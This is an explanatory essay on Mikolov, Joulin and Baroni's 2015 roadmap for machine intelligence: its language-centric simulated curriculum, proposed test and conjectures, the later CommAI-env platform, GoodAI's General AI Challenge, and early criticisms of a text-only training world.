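# "A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence" (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015): the proposal and what became of it

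## Where the proposal came from and what it assumed

*A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, by Tomas Mikolov, Armand Joulin and Marco Baroni, is a position paper on how to build a general-purpose artificial intelligence. The authors, all then at Facebook AI Research, posted it on 25 November 2015 and revised it in February 2016. Springer published it in 2018 in the proceedings of a 2016 computational linguistics conference. The paper contains no experiments. The authors describe the machine they want, sketch a simulated text world where a scripted teacher would train it, and offer conjectures about the memory and computation it would need. They acknowledge that they had no concrete design for the machine itself.

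Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni complained that researchers had spent decades on narrow, useful problems because solving AI in one go looked too hard. They proposed to define the goal first, then lay out small steps toward it, each building on the last. The goal was a machine that learns new concepts through communication about as fast as a person with similar prior knowledge. For example, a person who has mastered addition learns subtraction easily, and the machine should too.

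### The authors and their field in 2015

Mikolov came to the project from language modelling. A language model assigns a probability to a piece of text, usually by predicting each word from the words before it:

$$P(W)=\prod_i P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

For a long time, the standard way to estimate the probability of the next word was to count word sequences. Mikolov (2017) uses the example "this is a sentence" in his lecture slides, *Neural Networks for Natural Language Processing*. To estimate the chance that "a" follows "this is", one divides the number of times "this is a" occurs in a large body of text by the number of times "this is" occurs. A good model gives "this is a sentence" a higher probability than "sentence a is this". Models based on such counts, called n-grams, use only the previous word or two. A recurrent neural network instead updates a summary of the text with each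 word, so in principle it can use all the preceding text.

In practice such networks were hard to train. In an interview with TU Delft, Mikolov recalls building his first one for a master's thesis he began in 2006, and later spending days looking for a bug that ruined training on larger datasets. The cause was an occasional enormous gradient (the values used to adjust a network's weights), and his crude fix was to cap any value above a threshold. His best models then had roughly half the perplexity of the n-grams, where perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. He finished his PhD in Brno in 2012 and went to Google, where he, Chen and colleagues introduced word2vec in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). Word2vec is a fast method for turning each word into a list of numbers, or vector, by training a very simple network to predict words from their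 neighbours, or the neighbours from the word. Words with similar uses get similar vectors, and arithmetic on the vectors captures some relations between words. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". The group also released vectors trained on more than 100 billion words. So when Mikolov moved to Facebook in 2014, a year before the roadmap, he already knew well how much a model could learn from large amounts of plain text.

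With Joulin he turned to what it could not do. Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, looked for the simplest sequences that standard recurrent networks fail to learn. One was a run of *a*'s followed by an equal run of *b*'s. Once the first *b* appears, anyone who has counted the *a*'s can predict the rest. They gave the network a stack, a memory in which only the top item is within reach. At each step $t$ the network computes a probability of pushing a new value on and a probability of popping the top one off, and the new top is a blend of the two outcomes:

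$$s_t[0] = a_t[\text{PUSH}]\,\sigma(Dh_t) + a_t[\text{POP}]\,s_{t-1}[1]$$

Here $h_t$ is the network's running summary, $D$ is a set of learned weights, $\sigma$ is a function that maps its input to the range from 0 to 1, and $s_{t-1}[1]$ is the item that was just below the previous top of the stack. Because the blend varies smoothly, ordinary gradient training can tune it.

Joulin and Mikolov trained on runs shorter than 20 and tested on runs of up to 60. A plain recurrent network got 25% of the lengths right, fewer than it had seen in training. The stack network got all of them right, as did the LSTM, a stronger recurrent network with gated memory cells. Joulin and Mikolov thought that finer tuning would also give the LSTM perfect scores on their other counting tasks. Existing methods therefore had more trouble with memorising than with counting. The LSTM did not generalise when it had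 to reproduce an arbitrary string of symbols, while the stack network learned to do so in reverse order.

Baroni was a computational linguist with posts at Facebook and the University of Trento. He had worked on deriving the meanings of words and phrases from the words that appear around them in text.

In the month the roadmap appeared, Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer (2015), listed the laboratory's recent systems in *New Milestones in Artificial Intelligence Research*. They could separate the objects in a photograph, answer questions about short texts and pictures, predict with 90% accuracy whether a stack of blocks would fall, and play Go like a very strong human player. Each did its own job well, but Mikolov and colleagues wanted a machine that could also take on new kinds of task when instructed. Their example was a speech recogniser, which cannot be instructed to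 translate speech as well because a programmer has to add the extra modules by hand.

Two existing lines of work came closer to what they wanted. In reinforcement learning, nobody shows the system the right answer. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Earlier in 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind had published a single network design that learned a set of Atari video games from only the pixels and the score. It learned each game separately, though, and the roadmap's machine was to carry skills from one task into the next. Curriculum learning means ordering training examples from easy to hard. Joulin and Mikolov had done this by lengthening their strings as training went on. The roadmap emphasised the order of examples less than the growth of skills, with later tasks requiring abilities that the machine had acquired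 in earlier ones.

### From a manuscript to a roadmap

The idea dates from 2013, when Mikolov wrote an unpublished manuscript, "Incremental learning of algorithms", which several research groups discussed. In it he proposed training machines on small algorithmic tasks, because he knew of no technique that learned such tasks from a few examples and then learned related ones faster.

Related work first appeared publicly in February 2015, when Weston, Bordes and colleagues, including Joulin and Mikolov, released 20 sets of toy questions, known as the bAbI tasks, in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015). A small simulation, built like an old text adventure game, moves characters and objects between rooms and prints what happens. One example is "John is in the playground. John picked up the football. Where is the football?" Other tasks test counting, negation, simple deduction, finding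 a route between rooms, or explaining why a hungry character went to the kitchen. Answers are easy to mark because they are a single word or a short list, and the simulation uses a vocabulary of about 150 words.

Weston and colleagues argued for such artificial data partly because of how researchers behave. Researchers with a lot of real text, they said, tend to choose simple models, because simple models with more data outperform elaborate ones with less. N-gram models did well this way but were far from understanding anything. Small synthetic tasks, where a failure points to a specific missing skill, might help the field move beyond such models.

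Mikolov and colleagues shared that diagnosis but wanted more. They objected that the bAbI tasks involve no interaction, so a system cannot learn by talking to anyone, that they keep the usual split between training and test data, and that they were not designed so that solving one would help with another. In the first version they added that the tasks had no clear overarching purpose. In the revision they replaced that remark with the point that bAbI measures accuracy on unseen questions, whereas the roadmap's test is how few attempts a machine needs. The difference matters for artificial tasks because a program can generate as many training examples as a slow learner needs. The criticism is a little harsh, since bAbI's creators noted that the tasks could be used to measure how many examples a system needs, and they planned later tests that would combine the skills in earlier ones.

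An older source was Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, which suggested building a "child machine" and educating it through rewards and language. Mikolov and colleagues adopted the child and the sparse rewards, but not Turing's imitation game, because they were not trying to make a machine that could pass for a person. They wanted it to do what a person can do with a computer, an Internet connection and the ability to communicate. They also thought Turing wanted to build in more than they did, saying he expected sixty programmers to spend fifty years writing most of the child machine. This misreads Turing, whose view was closer to theirs than they thought. He gave that estimate for writing the whole program by hand, and proposed the child machine as a less laborious alternative, with a brain of "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

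Terry Winograd's blocks world, from around 1970, was an awkward precedent for the proposal. It also placed a program in a small simulated world and had it converse about that world in English, but the approach was abandoned when it failed to scale. Mikolov and colleagues attribute the failure to Winograd and others having entered all the knowledge by hand, so that every larger world required more manual work. They planned to script only the initial world. After that, they expected the machine to handle new situations, supplied by real people, through its own learning.

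### The assumptions

The authors decline to define intelligence. They ask what a machine would need in order to be useful to people, and answer that it must be able to communicate and learn. Without communication, nobody could tell the machine what to do or understand what it had done. They defend the need for learning by pointing to the failure of early symbolic AI, whose practitioners had hoped to program intelligence largely by hand. A machine that helps in situations its developers never foresaw has to change with experience, and its users must be able to correct its mistakes. Learning also requires motivation, which users provide through rewards.

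By "communication" Mikolov and colleagues meant language, and they called their approach "radically language-centric". Everything would enter and leave the machine as language or some code resembling it. The machine would browse the Internet by writing commands, and it would "see" by reading the labels that a separate object-recognition program attached to an image. They chose language because it is the easiest and most powerful means of communication people have, because much of human knowledge is already written down, and because a single channel keeps the machine simple. They made no claim about how the machine would work internally, and it would not need to reason in sentences or in the sentence-like "language of thought" that the philosopher Jerry Fodor had proposed for humans.

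They anticipated the objection that a machine taught through words might never acquire some of the skills people learn by looking at the world, since the world is continuous and words are discrete symbols. They replied that language also encodes a good deal about perception and that, if this wasn't enough, the machine could be given images as streams of bits, along with tasks about recognising shapes. They said this would require new scripts but no change to the design. This reply concedes little, because it treats vision as one more set of lessons, and they said little about how hard those lessons would be.

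The machine was also to start with almost no knowledge. One reason was what had become of Winograd's work. Another was that programs that followed written instructions, or played a game with the help of its manual, had impressive results but relied on designs tuned to the particular task and on expert knowledge of grammar built in by hand. These reasons count against hand-built knowledge, but much less against a machine that has first learned from some other source, such as a large library of text. The roadmap leaves reading until late. In the revised version the authors remark, "incidentally", that a machine that has learned to read could then use methods like word2vec to sort out ambiguous and vague words.

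"A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence" proposed starting in an artificial world because human teachers would slow down experiments at the stage when researchers most need to run them quickly. There was also no suitable data to use instead. Mikolov told students in 2017 that he and his co-authors knew of no dataset that could teach a machine to communicate. A scripted world also lets its designers control the difficulty. Even a correctly built machine may fail to learn if they raise it too fast, but they may never reach the final goals if they raise it too slowly. Mikolov and colleagues compared the simulation to a kindergarten and argued that machines, like people, should solve concrete problems first and extend the solutions by analogy, from finding a way through a maze to finding the right information in a pile of papers.

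Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni acknowledged that whoever scripts a toy world decides what is common in it, and may train a machine to excel at things that hardly matter outside. Their remedy was to bring in reality, "eventually" in the first version of the paper and "relatively soon" in the revision. They still held that putting a machine in front of people before it could handle basic problems in the simulation would be pointless and might badly mislead researchers. They left it to experiments to determine when a machine would be ready to leave the simulation.

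Last, they assumed that existing methods would not lead to machine intelligence. Some of the evidence came from their own work. The stack network could repeat a sequence backwards, but its design could not handle the small change of repeating it forwards. It also stored only data in its memory, not the procedures it had learned, so it could not reuse two old procedures when a new task required both. Mikolov and colleagues concluded that current methods were "far from adequate" and that the field needed genuinely new ones. Mikolov was similarly critical in his 2017 slides, saying that neural networks had improved accuracy in language processing by a few percent but did nothing there that older techniques completely failed to do. The failures he and Joulin had found were real, but they occurred in the fairly small networks of 2015, on artificial strings built from a handful of different symbols.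 The inference that larger versions of the same methods would also fall short was speculative, and Mikolov and colleagues do call their ideas about the machine's internal workings conjectures.

### The authors on risk

The first version does not discuss danger. In it, Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni imagined the Learner, their name for the machine in training, teaching other learning agents, replicating itself and "coordinating a large workforce". They cut that passage in the revision and added a paragraph on risk. They granted that people might put intelligent machines to dubious uses, as they might airplanes, space rockets or computers, but thought that science fiction films had skewed the public's view. They expected AI to be a tool that extends people's capacity to reason and solve problems, and did not expect computers to take over the world for reasons of their own.

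Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni called discussion of an AI's "friendliness", then the usual word for whether its goals would be good for humans, "at this moment premature". They expected it to take "years, if not decades" for basic intelligent machines to reach the point of competing with humans, which would leave enough time to discuss any existential threat. They did not argue that such threats were impossible. To control the machines, the plan relied mainly on users giving or withholding reward, and on a stated preference for machines whose behaviour people can interpret.

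## How the machine was to be taught

Mikolov and colleagues modelled their training world on a computer game. The Learner, the machine in training, is a character in the game. The Teacher is a program that sets the Learner tasks, rewards it and answers some of its questions. The Environment, another program, simulates a flat grid of cells with barriers such as walls and water, and objects such as pears and mugs. The Learner moves around by writing commands and reading the text that comes back, as in an old text adventure.

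### The training world

The Teacher can be quite a simple program. For each task it stores a few acceptable responses and gives reward only when the Learner's behaviour matches one of them exactly. It also has a fixed list of requests it can answer. Mikolov and colleagues accepted that a Learner taught this way would pick up only a very poor version of English. They wanted the simulation to produce a fast learner, and expected people to teach it the rest of the language afterwards.

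The Environment accepts an even more limited language of single commands, such as "I move" or "I turn left". Much of the Learner's work is therefore translating the Teacher's looser instructions into commands the Environment can execute. In the first version of the paper, Mikolov and colleagues added that the two languages should share some words. A Learner with no experience of swimming, if told to swim through a pond, could then try "I swim through the pond" and see what happens.

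The Learner has one input stream and one output stream, and prefixes distinguish the messages in each. In the input, "T:" marks a message from the Teacher, "E:" one from the Environment and "R:" a reward. The Learner writes "@T:" or "@E:" to address the Teacher or the Environment. A full stop ends each message. To add a person or a search engine, the designers would only need a new prefix, provided the Learner can learn the language used by the new participant.

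In the revised version the streams carry raw bits, so the Learner must first discover that bits form characters and characters form words. Mikolov and colleagues reasoned that a more convenient format would give the machine prior knowledge about its tasks. They made an exception for reward, which the Learner can identify from the start because it cannot learn without it. In *COMMAI*, Baroni, Joulin and colleagues (2017) later specified that the Learner receives one bit and sends one bit at each step.

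Reward is either 1 or -1, and the negative value steers the Learner away from dead ends and harmful behaviour. The Teacher controls most rewards, though the Environment might also issue some automatically, for events such as eating or getting hurt. Rewards come at the end of a task and grow rarer as the tasks get longer. In the Learner's "adulthood" they could stop altogether. Mikolov and colleagues hoped that by then the Learner would have acquired habits, such as curiosity, that would keep it learning without rewards.

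The tasks come in levels that build on one another. At first the Teacher rewards the Learner for repeating single characters, then words, then longer strings. The Learner next learns commands and their effects, then orders that take several actions, and finally how to reach goals such as "bring back food" without being told the steps. Within a level it can cycle through the tasks in any order, because their relative difficulty depends partly on how the Learner works. Mikolov and colleagues counted on a snowball effect, with each new skill combining with the old ones so that later tasks need much less coaching. They compared this to people, who should need less time to learn to surf the Web than to learn to spell.

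Between tasks, the Learner would have free time to explore the grid, question the Teacher, or "take a nap", which meant replaying recent experiences and reorganising what it had stored.

### From babbling to asking for directions

Most of the paper's teaching plan takes the form of invented dialogues, which begin after the Learner has mastered characters and can copy strings. In one, the Teacher writes "give order @E: I move". The Learner produces jumbles of characters, addressed first to nobody, then to the Teacher, then to the Environment, and gets no reward. Eventually it copies the Teacher's whole sentence, which contains the command, so the Environment moves the Learner forward and it receives a reward of 1. After further attempts it finds that "@E: I move" is enough.

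This lesson teaches the Learner to address the right recipient and to leave out whatever has no effect. It also shows why the levels matter. The command and its full stop come to 11 characters, counting spaces. An alphabet of 30 symbols allows $30^{11}$ strings of that length, or about 18 quadrillion, so a Learner that only babbled would practically never produce the right one. Random output would match a given single character far more often, about once in 256 attempts if each character takes eight bits. A Learner that has been through the earlier copying lessons can find the command much faster.

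The Teacher then asks for two commands at once, and the Learner has to send them separately because the Environment can't parse a compound order. After that, the Teacher stops supplying the exact commands and writes only "move and look", leaving the Learner to translate. Up to this point, the right words are enough to earn the reward. The next lesson is meant to make the Learner attend to what its words do in the world. Told to move, turn right and move, it issues three correct commands but runs into a barrier on the last and gets no reward.

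The task "pick an object" introduces categories. The Environment has no word for objects in general, so "I pick an object" gets no response. The Learner then goes through the names it knows. "I pick the apple" fails, but "I pick the pear" works because a pear is in front of it. Later the Teacher introduces the command "look", and the Learner finds that it can look first, read that there is a pear, and pick it. If the Learner knew 20 names, guessing in random order would take 10.5 attempts on average, while looking and picking always takes two commands. Mikolov and colleagues still wanted it to keep the guessing method, because looking fails in the dark.

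Next the Teacher names sequences of actions. It orders "move and move", rewards the Learner for doing so, and adds "this is called move two times". It then orders "move two times" and rewards the same behaviour. After a similar lesson with three moves, the Learner should be able to turn left three times with little further training. If it can, it has learned the counting words as separate parts that it can combine with any action.

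To follow the command "find an apple", the Learner must repeat actions in a loop. The Teacher first orders it to "move and look", and it sees grass. The Teacher repeats the order, the Learner sees an apple and gets its reward, and the Teacher says that this is called "find an apple". One such lesson is ambiguous, because the phrase could also mean "move and look twice". Mikolov and colleagues therefore prescribed several lessons of different lengths. If the apple turns up after five rounds in one lesson and two in another, the phrase cannot mean a fixed number of rounds, and the Learner should conclude that it means repeating the two actions until an apple appears. This rule fails when the Learner reaches a wall, and the Learner must then find a better way to search, or the Teacher must show it one.

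A long search is also wasteful when somebody knows where the apple is. So the Teacher writes "ask me how to find an apple". The Learner first sends the entire phrase to the Environment, when it should have addressed the Teacher and left out "ask me". Then it sends "how to find an apple" to the Teacher, which tells it to turn right, move twice and pick the apple. The Learner is rewarded once it has followed these directions. Later the Teacher mixes in tasks without telling the Learner to ask. The Learner could complete these by wandering, but would finish much sooner by asking. This prepares it for human users, who could give it directions in the same way.

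By the end of this stage the Learner would have a stock of small procedures, which the advanced tasks combine, as in "find somebody who will trade two apples for a banana". The dialogues show clearly what the Teacher would do, but at the key steps they assume that the Learner generalizes. The Teacher's script doesn't ensure that a machine that has learned "three times" for moving can apply it to turning. That depends on the Learner's internal design, which Mikolov and colleagues had left open.

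### Reward over time

The Learner's objective is to maximise its average reward over time. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the average over $T$ steps is

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Suppose one method of finding apples takes 4 steps and another takes 10, and the Teacher gives a reward of 1 for each apple. Over 1,000 steps, the fast method earns 250 rewards and the slow one earns 100. Users would never have to decide how much reward a success deserved, and the Learner would still have an incentive to use "@E: I move" instead of the longer sentence. Mikolov and colleagues also suggested measuring time by an ordinary clock, so that a machine that computed for hours between moves would have a lower average reward.

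Average reward suits a Learner whose life has no set end, because total reward then grows without limit for fast and slow learners alike. Discounting, which shrinks each reward a little for every step of delay, is more common in reinforcement learning. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) describes discounting in such endless tasks as a "crutch" for optimising the real objective, long-term average performance. Discounting also favours fast methods, but gives little weight to benefits that arrive very late.

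Delayed benefits were important to the roadmap, which gives the example of learning to read. This might be "boring and time-consuming" but would help in every later task that required information. Suppose the Learner gives up all reward for 1,000 steps to learn to read, and this raises its average reward per step from 0.1 to 0.25. It loses 100 rewards and recovers them in about 670 steps, so the objective favours learning to read. But the objective doesn't help the Learner discover this, because during those 1,000 steps it receives no sign that the effort is worthwhile. Mikolov and colleagues thought curiosity could be learned because it tends to raise later reward, but they offered no method for linking a reward to exploration that happened long before.

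### The proposed test

Mikolov and colleagues wanted their test to reflect how many attempts a machine needs, unlike accuracy scores such as those for the bAbI tasks. In his 2017 slides, Mikolov said it would be easy to build a machine that solved the simulated world's simple tasks after a "myriad of trials", but that this approach would not extend to complex problems.

In the revised paper, Mikolov and colleagues proposed counting how many new tasks a Learner masters in a fixed time. The Learner would have no separate training phase in which mistakes don't count. Every failed attempt would take time that it could have spent on another task, so it would have to choose its actions carefully from the beginning.

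Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni hoped to run the test as a public competition. Developers would have the complete simulated world for a limited period, and the organisers would then evaluate their Learners on considerably different tasks. The Teacher might speak a new language, or the grid might have a new layout and objects with unfamiliar uses. Learners that had never encountered commerce might have to buy and sell. This brings back a division between development and testing, but the organisers would measure how fast a Learner learned during testing, so a developer who had programmed in every answer from the practice world would gain little. The score would still depend on which tasks the organisers chose and what they counted as one task, and the paper gives no rule for either.

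### Conjectures about the machine

Although they had no concrete design for the Learner, Mikolov and colleagues offered three conjectures about the properties it would need.

Mikolov and colleagues considered long-term memory the key component. It should store skills as well as facts, and keep both available on demand. For example, the Learner might already be able to search an area, pick things up, find its way home and count to two. If the Teacher then asks it to find one apple and two bananas and bring them home, the Learner should retrieve the relevant skills, assemble a plan and carry it out, without needing thousands of examples of this errand. If the Teacher calls the errand "prepare breakfast", the Learner should store the plan under that name and be able to use it as part of a larger plan. The ability to combine skills would itself be a skill stored in memory. Mikolov and colleagues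 thought the machine could keep extending itself in this way even without reward.

Their second conjecture was that the Learner must be Turing-complete. A system is Turing-complete if, given enough memory and time, it can carry out any procedure that a computer program can. People can describe and follow such procedures, at least with pencil and paper, and Mikolov and colleagues argued that a useful machine should handle them too. A weaker system can't represent the general form of some patterns, though it may memorise enough cases to appear to have learned them.

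Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni give the example of repeating a sequence. A machine with a fixed number of internal states cannot repeat sequences of every length. With ten bits of memory it has 1,024 possible states, but there are 2,048 different strings of eleven 0s and 1s. At least two of those strings must leave it in the same state, and from then on it will produce the same output for both.

A machine that only memorizes can still look competent in a badly designed experiment. If the task is to repeat strings of five letters, a lookup table that lists every string with its answer needs $26^5 = 11{,}881{,}376$ entries. For six letters it needs about 309 million, and for ten letters about 141 trillion. A copying rule needs only a few lines at any length. It stores each letter until the end mark arrives, then writes the letters out in order. If a table has stored a million of the five-letter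 strings and the experimenter draws the test questions from that same million, the table scores 100%, just like the rule. On strings drawn from all the five-letter possibilities it scores about 8%, and on six-letter strings it scores zero. This is why Mikolov and colleagues wanted the machine to face unfamiliar tasks and have few attempts at them.

The argument works well against literal tables but is less informative about neural networks, which can learn something between a list of cases and a fully general rule. A system that can represent a rule also won't necessarily learn it. Joulin and Mikolov noted that a network with several stacks is in theory as powerful as a Turing-complete system, yet must still learn intricate interactions between the stacks. Ordinary gradient training was often not enough for their harder patterns, and they had to restart it from different random settings.

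Later experiments also suggest that a memory's form matters, not only its size. In *Repeat After Me* (2024), researchers gave language models two copies of a passage and the first word of a third, and tested whether they could finish the third. Some of the models were transformers, which can refer back to every earlier word of their input. The others compressed everything they had read into a state of fixed size. The smallest transformer did far better than the largest fixed-state model, even though the latter had enough bits in principle to hold the passage. When the researchers shuffled the words, which makes a passage harder to compress, the largest fixed-state model got none of the 300-word strings right. This supports the roadmap's view that copying is difficult for a machine with a fixed state, though the successful models did not store skills and build on them.

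The third conjecture was that the machine should grow. Mikolov and colleagues imagined many simple units working in parallel, with more added as tasks required. They took inspiration from John von Neumann's cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each update according to their neighbours, and from L-systems, sets of rules that expand strings of symbols step by step. New units would connect to the ones that produced them, so the machine's structure would reflect how its skills depended on each other.

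Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni considered the alternative of a model with fixed but "immensely large" capacity, and doubted that a useful structure would arise in it by itself. In support, they pointed out that people had designed the connection patterns of the most effective neural networks of the time to suit the problem. That is evidence that structure helps, but it doesn't show that a machine has to grow to acquire it.

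### What the graduate was to do

Reading comes near the end of the curriculum. The Teacher "should eventually teach" the Learner to read ordinary text, after which the Learner could look things up on the Internet. The paper gives no sample lesson for this step, although it may be the largest in the plan. The Teacher, a scripted program with a fixed list of replies, would have to prepare the Learner for text that people wrote for each other on every subject. Mikolov later described part of the transition in his slides, where experts would teach the machine first and the public would use it once it had basic communication skills.

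Mikolov and colleagues illustrate the result with Alice, an elderly woman who lives alone, and her son Bob. Bob tells the machine that, on a doctor's advice, his mother needs at least an hour of movement a day. The next day the machine asks Alice whether she feels like some light exercise, and she agrees to no more than 15 minutes. It finds her a yoga video of that length on the web. When she later mentions that she's going out for groceries, it looks up the walking speed of elderly people and the distances to nearby shops, and suggests a shop that is a round trip of about 45 minutes on foot, to complete the hour.

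The machine combines an instruction from one person with a limit set by another and retrieves the facts it needs, without having been programmed for this task or rewarded along the way. Mikolov and colleagues expected users to correct it mostly in words, since it would have learned to associate "No, don't do this again" with negative reward. They did not discuss what it should do if Alice and Bob wanted different things.

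Their examples for a scientist become harder. When a scientist asks for the density of gold, the machine looks up the answer, 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre. When she asks for a good starting point in reinforcement learning, it compares several websites and checks whether she prefers videos or articles and how much mathematics she knows. The question they cared about most was which direction in cancer research is most promising, and where a newcomer could make a real contribution. To answer it, the machine would read many papers, ask the researcher about her skills, her motivation and the time she had, and perhaps consult experts or do some research of its own, then guide her over several sessions.

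The machine was also meant to find bugs in programs and write new ones. Mikolov and colleagues saw this as an extension of the earliest lessons, in which the Learner turns "find an apple" into a sequence of commands for a simple processor. In the revised version, they predicted that intelligent machines could automate programming and that people would probably program computers just by talking to them in ordinary language.

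## Building it, testing it and the first criticism, 2015 to 2020

Mikolov presented the roadmap 17 days after posting it. The schedule of NIPS (2015), a leading machine learning conference, lists his presentation as an invited talk at a workshop on reasoning, attention and memory.

The same month Aidan Gomez, later a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, published an admiring essay, *On Creating Artificial Intelligence*. He found the order of events new. The machine starts out knowing nothing and shows that it can learn by learning to communicate. He was "in complete agreement" that a model should grow as its problems get harder, and he saw no need for a programmer to fix the size of a neural network in advance. If a network kept receiving unfamiliar data of a similar kind, it could add a sub-network for it. He also wanted networks to store unusual experiences and return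 to them later. Missing the idea of curiosity was, he wrote, an enormous oversight on his part, and he welcomed the Learner's free time as a way to encourage it.

Gomez expected researchers to work out how a machine could learn from few examples. The transformer does not grow as he advised, because its designers set its size before training starts.

### CommAI-env

Facebook turned the training world into open-source software called *CommAI-env* in 2016. InfoQ reported the release that October in *CommAI, a Training and Testing AI System by Facebook*. The program merges the roadmap's Teacher and Environment into one. To connect a Learner, a developer writes two short functions: one takes in a bit and returns a bit, and the other takes in the reward. The documentation includes a deliberately simple Learner that only replies with a full stop. Each reply takes eight steps because the Learner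 has to send 00101110 one bit at a time.

The tasks included counting, memorising lists and answering questions about them, and following directions through a world described in text. They came in random order, so a Learner also had to work out which kind of task it was facing. The developers believed that most of the tasks were beyond existing learning algorithms. For people who found the tasks trivial, the developers added a "scrambled" mode that replaced every word with a made-up one. Knowing English no longer helped, which put human players closer to the Learner's position, though they still saw words while the Learner received bits.

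At NIPS (2016), Facebook researchers held a day-long workshop on machine intelligence, where they introduced CommAI-env and asked for advice on making it "the ultimate benchmark for machine intelligence". They also planned a competition. Early in 2017, Baroni and colleagues described a simpler set of tasks for the platform, called CommAI-mini. In each one the environment describes a family of letter strings, then asks the Learner either to check a string against the description or to produce one that fits. An example is

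"description: AB or CD; verify: ABAB."

The description allows any string built by joining copies of AB and CD. ABAB splits into AB and AB, so the right answer is "true." ABCD would also pass, but ABBA would not, because its second half is BA. If the Learner answers correctly, it reads "right" and gets a reward. Otherwise it reads "wrong; correct: true."

A programmer could write a checker for this in a few lines, but the task is much harder for the Learner. It receives the 36-character question as 288 separate bits, assuming eight bits per character. The answer "true." takes 40 bits, so a Learner that sent random bits would produce it about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. The Learner could copy the right answer from the correction, but only after it has discovered that some of the incoming bits are corrections.

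Baroni and colleagues arranged the tasks in five sets. The first uses a single string, as in "description: AB; verify: ABAB", and gets harder as the string gets longer. The second adds "or", so the Learner has to remember several strings. The third adds "and", so every listed string must appear. For example, ABCFABAB fits "AB and CF", but ABAB does not. The Learner therefore has to track which strings it has already found. The fourth set adds "not". The fifth asks the Learner to produce a string that fits a description like those in the other four. The letters change every time, so memorising answers doesn't help. A Learner that has mastered checking strings should learn to produce them much faster.

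Baroni and colleagues conjectured that existing methods could not solve these tasks "without astronomical amounts of training examples". They reported no experiments and did not say how many examples would count as astronomical.

### The General AI Challenge

GoodAI ran a public competition on a modified CommAI-env from February to August 2017. Marek Rosa had founded the Prague company and funded it with $10 million after his video game studio did well.

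Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues (2017), in *General AI Challenge Round One*, set out what the GoodAI team was looking for. Let $\varrho(\alpha, T)$ be the number of steps that agent $\alpha$ needs to pass task $T$. An agent shows gradual learning if it passes a third task faster after passing two earlier ones than it would from scratch:

$$\varrho(\alpha_{(T_1,T_2)},\,T_3) < \varrho(\alpha,\,T_3)$$

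An agent meets the condition if, for example, it needs 5,000 steps to learn the third task from scratch but only 1,000 after learning the first two. Feyereisl and colleagues acknowledged that this is evidence of gradual learning, not proof. The agent also had to retain its old skills, because neural networks tend to lose them when they learn something new, which is known as catastrophic forgetting.

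GoodAI made the tasks easier by having agents exchange a byte with the environment at each step instead of a bit, and by adding a series of "micro-tasks" to prepare them for CommAI-mini. Feyereisl and colleagues considered the CommAI-mini tasks simple for an educated person but "tremendously complex" for an agent with no prior knowledge and few rewards. In the General AI Challenge's published code, an agent had to give ten correct answers in a row, by default, to pass one instance of a task. After enough passes it moved on to the next task, but nothing in its input indicated the change.

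More than 500 people from 56 countries registered, as Rosa (2017) reported in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge*. They sent in 13 submissions, eight of which included a working agent. GoodAI ran the agents for up to 24 hours on a secret curriculum, an extended and scrambled version of the public one. No agent finished it. The best agent solved close to 25% of the tasks, according to GoodAI's *Gradual learning*. The company therefore did not award the $15,000 first prize for agents.

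A second set of prizes was for promising designs. The jury, which included Mikolov, picked no winner there either, but split $7,000 among four finalists: a former astronaut, a software engineer, a physicist and a researcher in automatic programming.

The result is only weak evidence for the conjecture that the tasks were too hard for the methods of the time. The finalists were individuals, not large laboratories, and one had worked about 150 hours on evenings and weekends. Some agents spent their entire 24 hours on the first task. GoodAI also concluded that its interface, with 256 possible symbols, had caused unnecessary technical problems, and that some early tasks had moved on too quickly.

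The competition was even less informative about the roadmap. Mikolov and colleagues had argued that a good curriculum would speed up a good learner, and had said existing learners were not good enough. When an agent fails, it is hard to tell whether the agent or the curriculum is at fault. An agent that learned faster from level to level would have supported the plan, but none got far enough to test this properly. GoodAI intended to repeat the round in 2018, but its *Round results* lists only one round on gradual learning, followed by a contest for proposals to avoid a race between AI developers.

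### Objections to a world made of text

The most direct criticism of the roadmap came from a talk at the 2016 workshop. Gauthier and Mordatch (2016), in *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning*, agreed with much of it. They too wanted a machine to learn language to get things done, from a "parent" program that helps when asked. But they wanted the machine to see its world. In their example, an agent carrying a box of eggs has to put it down. It asks whether there is a table nearby, hears that there is one to its left, and puts the box on it. The table is missing a leg, so the box slides off and the eggs break.

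The agent could have asked about the legs, but then it might also have had to ask whether the table was solid or on fire, and it could not ask about everything. An image would have shown that a leg was missing, and the agent could have learned to look for that.

The speaker in the roadmap's world is a script, so somebody has to program it to mention the facts that matter, such as the leg, as a helpful speaker would. This leads to Gauthier and Mordatch's second objection, that simulating a three-legged table tipping over is much easier than writing a program that describes it well. They conceded that their argument has no natural stopping point, since one could equally insist that the agent hear sound waves instead of reading text. They chose simulated physics and vision, with messages as text, because researchers could work with these at the time.

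Rosa and a colleague from GoodAI raised the same issue more gently at the workshop. GoodAI was building a rival environment, School for AI, which placed its agent in a visual world. In *Consolidating the Search for General AI*, Rosa and Feyereisl thought this supported connecting words to what they refer to more directly. They considered it an open question how much sensory experience language requires, and called the two environments complementary.

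Baroni and colleagues responded in their 2017 paper, though without naming these critics. They explained that their tasks had to include instructions and feedback in simple language, but that the content could be anything. A task could send sensory data through the bit channel along with an instruction such as "move the red block over the blue block". This answers the charge that the design excludes perception, but it does not make perception easier to learn. Requiring the Learner to discover images in a stream of single bits would also sacrifice the simplicity that made text attractive in the first place.

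Rosa and Feyereisl's other concern was how to order tasks by difficulty. Visual tasks have a natural progression from simple patterns to complex ones. A machine that works only with text may represent the world in ways its designers do not expect, which makes it harder for them to judge which tasks will be easy for it.

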